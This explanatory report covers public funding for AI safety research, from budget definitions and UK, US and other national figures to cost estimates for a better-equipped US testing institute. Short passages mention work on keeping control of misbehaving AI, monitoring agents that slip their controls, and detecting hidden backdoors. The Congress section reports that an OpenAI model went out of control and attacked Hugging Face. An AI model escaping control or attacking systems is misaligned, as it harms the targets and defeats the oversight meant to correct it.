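# How much public money AI safety research needs, and what the budgets of other risk fields show

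## What counts as public funding for AI safety research?

AI safety research is research meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does), evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do) and the prevention of misuse, such as using a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI companies do much of this work, and private foundations have long paid for research outside the companies. Governments became involved later. In 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States each set up an institute for testing advanced AI. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is part of the National Institute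 of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards.

How much governments should spend on AI safety research is an open question. For CAISI alone, figures range from the roughly $10 million that Congress provided for 2026 to the $850 million a year that IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated by scaling the British effort up to the size of the American budget. Much of that gap arises because people count different activities, quote different stages of a budget, and mean different things by "need", though they also disagree about how dangerous AI is.

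### What the money buys

Public funding is money that a government provides from taxes, borrowing or compulsory fees. In this area it buys at least four different things.

Research grants go to outside researchers, mostly at universities. The National Science Foundation makes such grants. It is a primary source of federal money for university research outside medicine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

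A testing institute hires its own scientists to examine AI models, often before their public release. The AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, has more than 100 technical staff. It also gives grants, and lists over £15 million of them alongside funding of £66 million per financial year. Some of the grant money may come from that funding, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

Standards work, NIST's traditional role, means getting experts and firms to agree on how to measure a risk and what counts as good practice. IFP's examples are the design of secure government data centres and the handling of incidents.

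Finally, a regulator writes binding rules, issues licences and punishes firms that break them, whereas CAISI tests companies' proprietary models where it has an agreement with the developer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls and sits in the same department as NIST, has $235 million for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is more than twenty times CAISI's budget, and it pays for export control rather than research, so including the whole Bureau in a tally of "AI oversight" would greatly distort the total. Comparing an AI testing institute with a nuclear regulator raises the same problem, because the two do different jobs.

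### How the boundary changes the total

The amount of public funding for AI safety research in the UK's October 2026 Budget depends on which items are counted. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists several investments under the heading "AI Security". One, an additional £120 million for AISI, clearly pays for AI safety research. The others are a biosecurity initiative, a "National Cyber Shield" and a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Journalists reported larger totals because the Chancellor's plans also included money for British chips and AI companies. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, put the AI package at over £600 million. Two days later, Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British tech firms together.

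| What the count includes | Total |
|---|---|
| AISI only | £120m |
| AISI and the biosecurity initiative (£165m) | £285m |
| The above and the two cyber-defence items (£60m and £70m) | £415m |
| The AI package, as reported by Stan | over £600m |
| AI safety and support for tech firms, as reported by Koopman | over £700m |

There is a case for the £415 million, because AISI itself studies how AI could assist cyberattacks, and better defences would limit the damage if an attacker got that help. Still, most of the extra £295 million seems to pay for using AI against other threats. The biosecurity money, for example, includes £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. That may be an excellent use of money, but it won't help anyone judge whether a new model is safe to release.

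It is also unclear whether work on fairness and other social effects of AI counts as safety research. *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal*, an issue brief by the AI policy think tank IAPS, quotes the administration's request for fiscal year 2025, which sought $65 million for the Commerce Department to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI". The sum was to cover the new AI Safety Institute as well as protection against AI's "societal risks". A large part of it could count as safety funding if safety includes discrimination and privacy, but only some of it counts under the narrower definition, and the amount can't be worked out from the request's wording.

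Budgets for general AI research can include money for safety research. In the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress list the previous year's funding as $1.85 billion for NIST, including $55 million for AI research and measurement science, of which $10 million was for CAISI. Counting all of NIST's AI work makes the US figure five and a half times as large as counting CAISI alone. Adding the $55 million and the $10 million would count CAISI's money twice.

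### Whose money it is

Money that AI developers spend on their own safety teams is not public funding, and neither are donations from foundations and individuals, even when they support the same research as public money. In practice, the three kinds of funding get mixed.

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab combines public and private money. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits for using their own AI models. The project could be described as a £300 million lab, but two thirds of that would be company credits, which can't pay a biologist's salary and may cost the companies less than their face value. Grant programmes can also mix public and private money. The National Science Foundation's $20 million for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024 included $5 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Some members of Congress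 want a permanent channel for private contributions. Their EPIC Act would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation, through which, as IFP explains, companies and philanthropists could support CAISI's fellowships and partnerships. CAISI would still need money from Congress for its core work.

Fees cause the opposite confusion, because they are public money that may not appear in a budget table. The US Patent and Trademark Office has a 2026 budget of $4.956 billion and collects the same amount in fees from applicants, so the Congressional Research Service lists its net cost as zero. Taxpayers don't pay for the office, but its budget is still public funding because the government sets the fees and decides how to use them. Funding a regulator through charges on the firms it regulates is called fee recovery.

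Support in kind is even harder to classify. AISI has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion, but it shares those machines with other users, so adding that figure to the £66 million would overstate AISI's public funding.

### From a request to actual spending

A US budget figure may come from any of several stages of the budget process, and only the later stages involve actual money. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal year 2027 (FY2027) began in October 2026.

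The President opens the process with a budget request, due in early February, which is only a proposal. Congress then acts in two steps, as *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (Heniff, 2012) explains. An authorisation is a law that creates or continues an agency or programme and permits a level of spending on it. An appropriation is the later law that provides the money. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes an appropriation as "budget authority", meaning permission to enter into commitments such as contracts. These commitments are called obligations, and the money is spent only when the agency makes the resulting payments, called outlays. Most appropriations allow an agency to take on commitments during one fiscal year only, though Congress sometimes provides money for several years or with no time limit.

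CAISI's funding figure differs at nearly every stage of the budget process. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for FY2026, and the administration requested $27 million for FY2027. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, which a House committee approved unanimously in June 2026, would authorise $20 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called that level "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million.

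In the explanatory statement for the 2026 appropriations, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research but "up to" $10 million on CAISI. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on CAISI and still follow the instruction. Such documents may not bind an agency. Saturno and Lynch note that the reports in which committees explain their intentions are not law unless the act itself adopts them, though agencies tend to follow them anyway.

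Budget requests are poor forecasts of funding and can be too high or too low. CAISI's predecessor would have shared in the $65 million request for FY2025, but FedScoop reports that the institute received $10 million that year, the same as in the years before and after. For FY2027, the administration wants to raise CAISI's budget while cutting NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. Funding may still be undecided when the fiscal year starts. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its FY2027 bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. When Congress is late, it can pass a continuing resolution, a law that provides temporary funding.

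An enacted total can mislead too. NIST's main research account grew to about $1,249 million in FY2026, but NIST (2026) shows that $405 million of this was for projects that Congress had picked, many of them outside the agency. Money for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell from $857 million to $844 million.

### Years, prices and people

A multi-year pledge has to be converted to a yearly figure before it can be compared with an annual budget. Obernolte's bill would provide $120 million for CAISI over six years, FY2027 through FY2032, which averages $20 million a year. Britain's additional £120 million for AISI is harder to convert because the Treasury's line on it doesn't give a number of years. If AISI gets the money in one year, its annual funding rises from £66 million to £186 million. If the money is spread evenly over four years, the annual figure would be £96 million.

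Loans and set-up costs also need careful counting. CAISI has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. IFP counts half of it towards 2026, so it puts that year's budget at $15 million, while others report $10 million. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo proposing a much larger CAISI, estimates running costs of $67–155 million a year and set-up costs of another $155–275 million. If all the set-up money were spent in the first year, that year would cost $222–430 million, but later years would cost only the running amount.

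Comparisons over time should use figures adjusted for inflation. With inflation at 3% a year, the third of CAISI's three successive $10 million budgets buys only what $9.4 million would have bought in the first year.

Budget writers compare staffing in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full-time for a year, or two people working half-time. An FTE costs well over the salary because it includes benefits and overheads. To cover these, IFP multiplies a federal salary of $195,200 by 1.8, which gives about $350,000. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 28 people for a year, if they use no computing beyond what the overheads cover.

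### What "needed" can mean

People who agree on what to count and which stage of the budget to quote could still give very different answers to "how much does AI safety need?", because the question has at least three meanings.

"Need" can mean enough money to carry out the tasks a government has assigned, which is the usual meaning in budget hearings. The amount depends on what the tasks are and how thoroughly staff are expected to do them. IFP estimates that a "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million. When Obernolte withdrew the $100 million amendment, he conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI required "to do its job".

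Economists would more naturally use "need" to mean the level of spending beyond which more isn't worth its cost. Write B(S) for the value of the harm that a budget of S prevents. More spending is worthwhile as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm, so the right budget is where B′(S) = 1, assuming that returns diminish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger is a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A first $10 million lowers its probability by 1 in 50,000, which is worth $20 million. A second $10 million lowers it by a further 1 in 200,000, which is worth $5 million. Together they bring $25 million of benefit for $20 million, even though the second $10 million returns only half its cost. Showing that a programme's benefits exceed its costs therefore doesn't show that its budget is the right size.

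The third meaning is the amount the field can spend well now. This is its absorptive capacity, the new money it can take in over a given period without a sharp fall in the value of the work. A government might have good reason to spend $1 billion a year eventually but be unable to spend even $100 million well next year. Capacity depends on trained people, computing and good projects, and sometimes on law. Obernolte's bill, for example, limits the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire, whatever its budget. Capacity also varies within the field. IFP thinks that work on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, still an open research problem, could take on many more staff before returns diminished.

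Analysts estimate how much money is needed in three main ways, each suited to a different meaning of "needed". A bottom-up estimate adds up the staff, computing and other costs of each assigned task. The same method can measure absorptive capacity if it lists fundable projects and available researchers instead of tasks. A cost-benefit estimate starts from the value of the harm avoided and the effect of spending on the risk. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses when to stop adding money, but it depends on the effect of spending, which nobody has measured well for AI.

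The remaining method is benchmarking, which takes what a government spends on a comparable activity, such as nuclear safety, and scales it to AI. This does not directly answer any of the three questions. It shows what a government was willing to pay, which is evidence of what spending is worthwhile only if that budget was about right. The result also depends on how the budget is scaled. IFP's $850 million figure applies the UK institute's share of UK government spending to the US, and is ten times the cost IFP found by adding up CAISI's tasks.

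## How much do governments spend on AI safety now?

Governments that publish figures were spending roughly $125 million a year on AI safety research before the UK's October 2026 Budget, and more than four fifths of it came from the UK. AISI's £66 million a year was worth $88 million at the exchange rate in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The rest of the estimate is CAISI's $10 million, about $7 million a year for Canada's institute, and about $20 million a year for a programme at ARIA, the UK's agency for high-risk research.

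The UK has since promised AISI another £120 million. That would raise the total to about $165 million a year if AISI spends the money over four years, or to about $285 million for a single year if it spends everything at once.

These totals are minimums because they leave out countries and grant programmes whose safety spending is hard to separate from other spending. The sums in the table are official, but converting multi-year sums to yearly figures takes some guesswork.

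| Country | Recipient | Amount | Date and period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI | £66m | Each financial year | Testing, research and grants |
| UK | AISI, additional money | £120m | Announced 24 October 2026, no period given | Testing, research and technical standards |
| UK | National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Announced 28 October 2026, no period given | Detecting and responding to AI systems outside their intended controls |
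| UK | Alignment Project | Over £27m | Total at early 2026 | Alignment research, partly with company money |
| UK | ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | £59m | Several years, from 2024 | Mathematical guarantees about AI behaviour |
| US | CAISI | Up to $10m | FY2026 | Research, standards and testing |
| US | CAISI, loan | $10m | Two years | Extra working budget |
| US | NIST's AI work, including CAISI | At least $55m | FY2026 | AI research and measurement |
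| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | Five years, from 2024–25 | Research on advanced AI risks |
| EU | Contractors for the AI Office | About €9m | 2025 tender, several years | Technical help in assessing AI risks |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | S$50m | Announced 2022, several years | Research on trustworthy technology, including AI |

### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its core funding comes with "long-term resourcing commitments". This funding pays for research on problems ranging from how much AI helps with cyberattacks to whether people could keep control of a system that doesn't behave as intended.

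The £120 million is on top of that. HM Treasury gave a yearly figure for some parts of its October plan, such as £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs, but only a lump sum for AISI.

In the Budget four days later, the Chancellor confirmed the £120 million and added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. Koopman reported that the unit will develop ways to monitor AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and respond when they go wrong. This is closer to AI safety than most of the package, because the danger comes from the AI system's own behaviour. But a unit that responds to incidents may do little research, so it isn't clear that all £40 million should count. Including all of it brings the new money for AI safety to £160 million.

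The rest of the package is mostly for other things. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the items announced on 24 October and got £621 million, a total the government had not presented. That total includes £206 million for purposes such as a chip-design academy, local partnerships and a fund that invests in British AI companies. The Budget then added £40 million for the new unit and £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools, bringing the total to £685 million. AISI and the new unit get 23% of that.

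The UK also funds outside researchers. Its largest scheme is AISI's Alignment Project, which makes grants for alignment research. The project has over £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but some of this is private money. OpenAI is giving £5.6 million, and Microsoft and other private backers are providing part of the remaining £21 million or so. Canada's institute has also backed the project since it launched in 2025. Adding the full £27 million to the British and Canadian institutes' budgets would therefore include company money and probably count some public money twice.

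Two smaller schemes raise similar problems. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million AISI programme with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. AISI runs the fund, so the money may already be in its budget. Sims reported in *Security Matters* that the Laboratory for AI Security Research started with £8.22 million from the government and invited companies to add more. AISI is a partner, but the laboratory's stated aims are cyber resilience and economic growth, so only part of its work is likely to be AI safety research.

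ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is easier to classify. It funds work on mathematical models of the world and on proofs that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. The estimate at the start of this section assumes the programme's £59 million lasts four years. If ARIA spends it more slowly, the yearly figure will be lower.

General AI research gets far more. UK Research and Innovation, the country's largest public research funder, has £1.6 billion for AI until the end of the decade, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Over four years, that would be £400 million a year, or six times AISI's core funding. Some of it will probably pay for safety research at universities, but the total doesn't show how much.

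### The United States

CAISI's $10 million is the clearest American figure, but the federal government spends more than that on AI safety. NIST has at least another $45 million for AI. In an April letter to House appropriators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations described NIST's AI work as including interpretability, testing, security and evaluation (ARI, 2026). All four can be AI safety research. But NIST also develops general measurement methods that would be useful even if advanced AI posed no serious danger, so it probably spends between $10 million and $55 million on AI safety.

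The loan gives CAISI more to spend for now, but if NIST has to repay it, the money will come out of later budgets. A loan also can't support permanent staff for long.

CAISI received about one dollar in every 7,800 from the bill that funds it, which Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* puts at $78 billion. The House approved the bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, but these votes are weak evidence of support for CAISI because the bill also covered NASA, the Justice Department and the weather service.

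CAISI still has no final budget for FY2027, which began in October. The administration requested $27 million, but the House and Senate have separate bills and neither has become law. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a continuing resolution is funding agencies until 11 December while negotiations continue. Such resolutions usually fund agencies at about the previous year's rate, which for CAISI would be no more than $10 million a year.

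Spending on AI safety by the National Science Foundation (NSF) is harder to count. The NSF has $8.75 billion for FY2026, including $30 million for a pilot scheme that gives researchers access to computing and other AI resources. Public funding for its AI safety programme of 2023 and 2024 averaged $7.5 million a year, less than 0.1% of its current budget. Other NSF grants may well support safety research under headings such as security or machine learning, but finding them would mean reading the grants one by one.

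The NSF's future budget is also very uncertain. For FY2027, the administration requested about $3.96 billion, the House committee proposed $7 billion, and the Senate bill provides about $8.83 billion. The administration wants to concentrate the remaining money on AI and a few other priorities, so a cut wouldn't necessarily reduce safety research, but there's no guarantee that any of the AI money would go to safety. The Stand Up for Science Foundation notes that members of Congress are increasingly worried that agencies are delaying or redirecting money, or failing to spend it. Researchers can therefore receive less than Congress appropriates.

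### Comparing countries

AISI's £66 million comes to about $1.30 for each UK resident, while CAISI's $10 million comes to about 3 cents for each US resident. Counting all of NIST's $55 million for AI raises the US figure to 16 cents, about an eighth of the UK figure.

A country's spending on AI safety is a poor measure of the protection it gets. Britain's AISI tests leading models before their release, and most of the companies that make those models are American. If it finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, users everywhere benefit. AISI also gives away many of its testing tools. Governments therefore have some reason to leave the work to others, though a government may not want to rely on another country's tests for its national security.

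Canada's 2024 federal budget provided C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute. That averages C$10 million a year, or about 17 US cents per resident. This is a little less than the US spends through CAISI, but several times as much per person.

The European Union is harder to compare because it has focused more on regulation. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and most of its staff costs are for regulation rather than research. The €9 million tender in the table is closer to AI safety research, because it pays contractors to help the office assess dangers such as loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons. The EU also funds AI research through its general science programmes, where safety is one topic among many.

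AI safety budgets in Asia are hard to isolate because of how the institutes are set up. Singapore designated its existing Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute in 2024, two years after announcing S$50 million for the centre. The centre also works on privacy technology, so counting the whole sum would overstate spending on AI safety. Japan placed its AI safety institute inside a public agency for information technology, and South Korea put its own inside a large electronics research institute. Either institute's budget may leave out staff and computing provided by its host.

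China's counterpart to AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started in 2025 as a network of existing institutions, so it has no directly comparable budget. Chinese public money does reach safety researchers, for example at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which publishes work on AI safety but also builds its own models. So the lack of a Chinese total is only weak evidence that China spends little.

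### Foundations, companies and investment

Foundations may spend about as much as governments. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on grants for technical AI safety research. At that pace it would spend $96 million a year, slightly more than AISI's core funding. This estimate is based on only one call for proposals and excludes the foundation's other AI grants, which pay for policy work and training.

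Large pledges make philanthropic totals even less certain. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience". The announcement didn't divide the money between the two or set a timetable. If 1% went to AI safety research, that would be $250 million, twice the estimate of yearly public spending before the UK Budget. A tally of safety funding shouldn't include the whole $25 billion, but it could be far too low if it left the pledge out.

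Companies probably spend more on AI safety than governments or foundations do, but estimates are mostly guesses because developers don't usually report safety as a separate cost and the work overlaps with product development. Training a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon is clearly safety work, but the same team may use the same methods to make the model more useful to customers.

A worldwide total for AI safety spending can depend heavily on one assumption about one company. Anthropic, for example, had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Reuters. If 1% of that went to safety, it would be $120 million, more than AISI's core funding. If 10% did, it would be $1.2 billion, almost ten times the $125 million that governments were spending. Both percentages are hypothetical and aren't estimates of Anthropic's safety spending.

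Pledges of computing power don't reliably show how much is spent on safety. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the alignment of superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. Converting the pledge into dollars and counting it as four years of safety spending would have produced a very large figure for work that mostly didn't happen as planned.

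The disclosed contributions are smaller, but still large compared with some public budgets. OpenAI's £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) for the Alignment Project is three quarters of CAISI's appropriation. OpenAI and Anthropic are each giving the UK's biosecurity lab up to £100 million in kind, and Anthropic's contribution includes technical support as well as model credits, as EconoTimes reported.

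Private investment in American AI companies reached $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. CAISI's predecessor had about $10 million at the time, or one dollar for every $10,900 of private investment. This ratio can't be used to work out how much governments should spend, because the necessary spending on safety needn't rise in line with investment. The same test can be useful for both a model and a successor that costs ten times as much.

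### Why published totals differ several-fold

For the UK and the US alone, the same official figures can give a total of $98 million or $752 million, depending on what is included. The low total includes only AISI's core funding and CAISI's appropriation. The high total adds all of NIST's money for AI, the four security items in the UK's October plan and the £40 million agentic unit, with the new British money counted as one year's spending.

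A large part of the gap between the high and low counts is due to timing. If the UK spends the new money over four years, the high count falls from $752 million to about $295 million. Removing the biosecurity and cyber-defence items, the agentic unit and the rest of NIST's AI work lowers it further, to about $140 million. The remaining gap is AISI's extra £120 million, spread over four years.

Mixing public and private money can widen the gap further. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's backing at up to £300 million. Counting all of it as public spending would add about $270 million of company support to the total. If a total also includes companies' own safety teams, guesses about their budgets can easily exceed every official figure.

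Older counts also miss later changes in the field. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a widely read tally from July 2023, drew heavily on foundations' grant records. It predates the announcements of the UK and US AI safety institutes by several months, so its original figures are useful for the history of the field but not for judging what governments spend today.

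## What would a well-equipped government AI safety institute cost?

A well-equipped American institute would probably cost between $80 million and $160 million a year, compared with CAISI's current $10 million. If it needed its own secure site for holding companies' models, setting that up could cost another $155–275 million.

These figures are based on two published budgets. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts its "equipped" CAISI at $84 million a year, and FAS puts its more ambitious "CAISI+" at $67–155 million plus the set-up cost. Both are bottom-up estimates, so they depend on which tasks were included and on the price assigned to each, which is easier to check than the choice of tasks.

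### How IFP reaches $84 million

IFP began with the jobs the government had already given CAISI in the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025, and in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement of CAISI's new role. It grouped them into four workstreams and estimated a staff cost for each. Dividing those costs by IFP's cost per person gives almost exactly whole numbers, so the last column probably shows the headcounts IFP used.

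| Workstream | Staff cost | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | $13.7m | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2m | 29 |
| Total | $52.0m | 148 |

The remaining $32 million pays for everything else. IFP adds leaders and support staff, then 10% of all staff costs for other overheads. On top of that subtotal it adds 10% for outside contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The whole budget can be written as one formula, where N is the number of staff:

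Total = N × $351,360 × 1.10 × 1.18

That comes to about $456,000 per person. At that rate, $84 million pays for 184 people, which leaves 36 leaders and support staff for the 148 specialists, or about one for every four. IFP gives a ratio of one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which would lower the total to $74–79 million. The difference may be because IFP counted leaders separately.

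IFP may also have counted some overheads twice. Its 1.8 multiplier on a top-grade federal salary comes from NIST's own ratio of internal operating costs to salaries. The multiplier should already cover many overheads, so it isn't clear what the extra 10% is for. Without that 10%, the total would be about $76 million. IFP also uses the same salary for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior scientists. None of these problems changes the result by more than about an eighth.

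The "limited" CAISI, at $26 million, would have about 57 people by the same formula. It would run its core tests on new American and foreign models, checking for the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack skills, hidden backdoors and Chinese state propaganda. It would also send a small team to international standards bodies and meet with outside groups twice a year. It could do little to help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects, or to incorporate AI incidents into industry standards. The equipped version would do both and test more models more often.

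IFP based its staffing estimate for CAISI on conversations with people at AI testing organisations and on comparisons with institutes such as AISI. The estimate may therefore be too low if AISI itself has too few people for its job.

### What CAISI+ adds

CAISI+ would test models too, but FAS gives it two larger jobs: warning the President and the National Security Council directly about AI emergencies, and carrying out and funding research on alignment, control and security. It would employ 80–150 technical staff.

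The set-up cost is mainly for security. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers a developer produces by training the model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so an institute that holds them becomes a target for foreign intelligence services. FAS therefore proposes an "air-gapped" site, with no connection to outside networks, built to Security Level 5. That level is the highest in a scheme by the research organisation RAND and is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

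The computers would be a small part of the cost. FAS cites an estimate that a testing cluster needs 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the servers and networking, the cluster would cost $6–26 million, less than a tenth of the set-up budget at either end. Most of the rest would presumably go on the building and its protection.

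It is hard to know how reliable the set-up figure is. FAS expected that reaching this level of security would take new research, which usually brings a risk of overruns. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that such sites can be built now with proven technologies. RAND's design has fixed software and limited connectivity, though, which would be awkward for researchers who keep changing their tools.

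FAS suggests ways to defer some of the cost. The centre could begin at the Energy Department's existing laboratories and keep using them for less sensitive tests after the secure site opens. It could also do without the secure site and test models on the developers' own systems, but FAS thinks this would severely limit what the centre could learn, because it couldn't safely examine a model's internals.

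CAISI+ would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion over five years if it ran at full size throughout. IFP's equipped CAISI would cost $420 million over the same period.

### Why the two budgets differ

The two institutes would have similar numbers of specialists, so headcount explains little of the difference.

| | Equipped CAISI (IFP) | CAISI+ (FAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | About 148 | 80–150 |
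| Running cost | $84m a year | $67–155m a year |
| Running cost per specialist | $0.57m | $0.84–1.03m |
| Computing | About $5.7m a year | Own secure cluster, plus national laboratories |
| Outside work | About $7.1m a year in contracts and grants | Funds research on alignment, control and security |
| Set-up cost | None listed | $155–275m |

On FAS's staffing shares, policy and support workers would make up about 30% of CAISI+, so 80–150 technical staff implies 114–214 people in all. At IFP's staff rates, they would cost $40–75 million a year. That leaves $27–80 million for computing, security, outside research and any pay above IFP's level, compared with $19 million in IFP's budget.

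The choice between the budgets therefore depends largely on whether the government should hold models itself and pay for research. Most of IFP's tasks require neither. IFP also expects other departments to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, so those departments would pay part of the cost of its CAISI.

A third proposal suggests that staff can cost much less. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* calls for a laboratory that the Commerce Department would sponsor but an outside organisation would run. Its model for the full-sized version is the Software Engineering Institute, which does similar contract research for the Defense Department with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. That is about $186,000 per person, so IFP's 184 people would cost $34 million. An AI testing institute would probably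 have to pay more, though, because it would be competing with AI companies for staff.

### Changing the inputs

IFP's formula makes it possible to see which assumptions matter. The table changes three of them, starting from $84 million.

| Change | New total | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists earn twice the federal pay cap | $113m | $29m |
| Twice the computing | $90m | $6m |
| Twice as many models tested | $110m | $26m |
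| All three | $158m | $74m |

Pay has the largest effect on the total. The Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhDs joining AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and that senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. In the first row, all 148 specialists earn the new PhD's rate, about $390,000, while office costs and support salaries stay the same. If 15 of them earned the senior rate instead, the total would rise to about $122 million. Applying IFP's percentages to the higher salaries would give $151 million for the first row, but paying scientists more doesn't increase the office space they need.

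Even if Congress gave CAISI the money, it couldn't simply pay these salaries. IFP points to special hiring authorities that allow some pay above the normal cap, but they don't let the agency match industry pay in general. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, also blames slow hiring and rules that make officials sell investments. Those rules are a serious obstacle for researchers with shares in AI companies. An outside laboratory would have more freedom to set pay.

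Doubling the computing budget makes little difference because IFP allows only about $5.7 million for it. Spending on computing would have to grow sixfold to add as much as the pay rise. That could happen, because evaluators increasingly test AI agents on long tasks, and each attempt can use far more computing than answering a short question.

Testing twice as many models would less than double the budget, because staff can reuse a test on many models. The third row doubles the 39-person monitoring and testing team, its share of support and contracts, and all the computing. The resulting estimate is probably too high, since part of that team would study how other countries use AI, which doesn't depend on the number of models. AI could also do some of the work. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out why it passed or failed, and current models can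 do much of this reading. People would still have to check the results, especially when the model doing the reading might share the tested model's faults.

With all three changes, the total slightly exceeds the top of FAS's range for running costs, even without a secure site. If CAISI must compete for senior AI researchers, $84 million is a low estimate.

### What Congress considered in 2026

Congress has discussed much smaller sums. The smallest was in Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), drafted in April, which would authorise $10 million for CAISI in FY2027. In June, NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) showed a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million. IFP reports the request as $27 million. Either amount would roughly pay for IFP's limited CAISI.

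By IFP's formula, the $20 million a year in Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would pay for about 44 people, which is fewer than even the limited CAISI would need. He told the House science committee on 25 June that the centre would have too many responsibilities for that sum. The $100 million in his amendment would pay for about 219 people, or for IFP's 184 people with a little over half of the pay rise in the table.

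Obernolte withdrew the amendment. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill's progress, Roll Call reported. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's top Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment. Obernolte admitted that the right sum wasn't yet known but expected it to be clearer by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. A proposal to lift the bill's limit on technical experts was also withdrawn, because Obernolte didn't know how many would be needed.

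The uncertainty Obernolte candidly acknowledged didn't justify staying at $20 million, because both published budgets for a full-sized centre start at more than three times that amount. Authorising $100 million also wouldn't have forced Congress to provide the money.

The White House was sympathetic too. At a hearing on 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the President's chief science adviser, told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Kratsios wanted to bring talented people into government for short tours of duty, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Obernolte cited the attack as a reason for urgency and again put the likely need at close to $100 million a year. But Kratsios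 didn't name a sum, and he said total federal research funding would fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

Obernolte was also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a broader draft bill that would write CAISI into law and set safety rules for the most advanced models. It would also override many state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). The bill could give CAISI a more secure legal footing, but it would tie an agency that both parties support to the much more contentious question of whether to override state laws. Someone who wanted a larger CAISI might still oppose the bill to protect their state's laws.

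None of this has yet brought CAISI more money. By mid-September, AI legislation had stalled in Congress, and some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. If any of these bills doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

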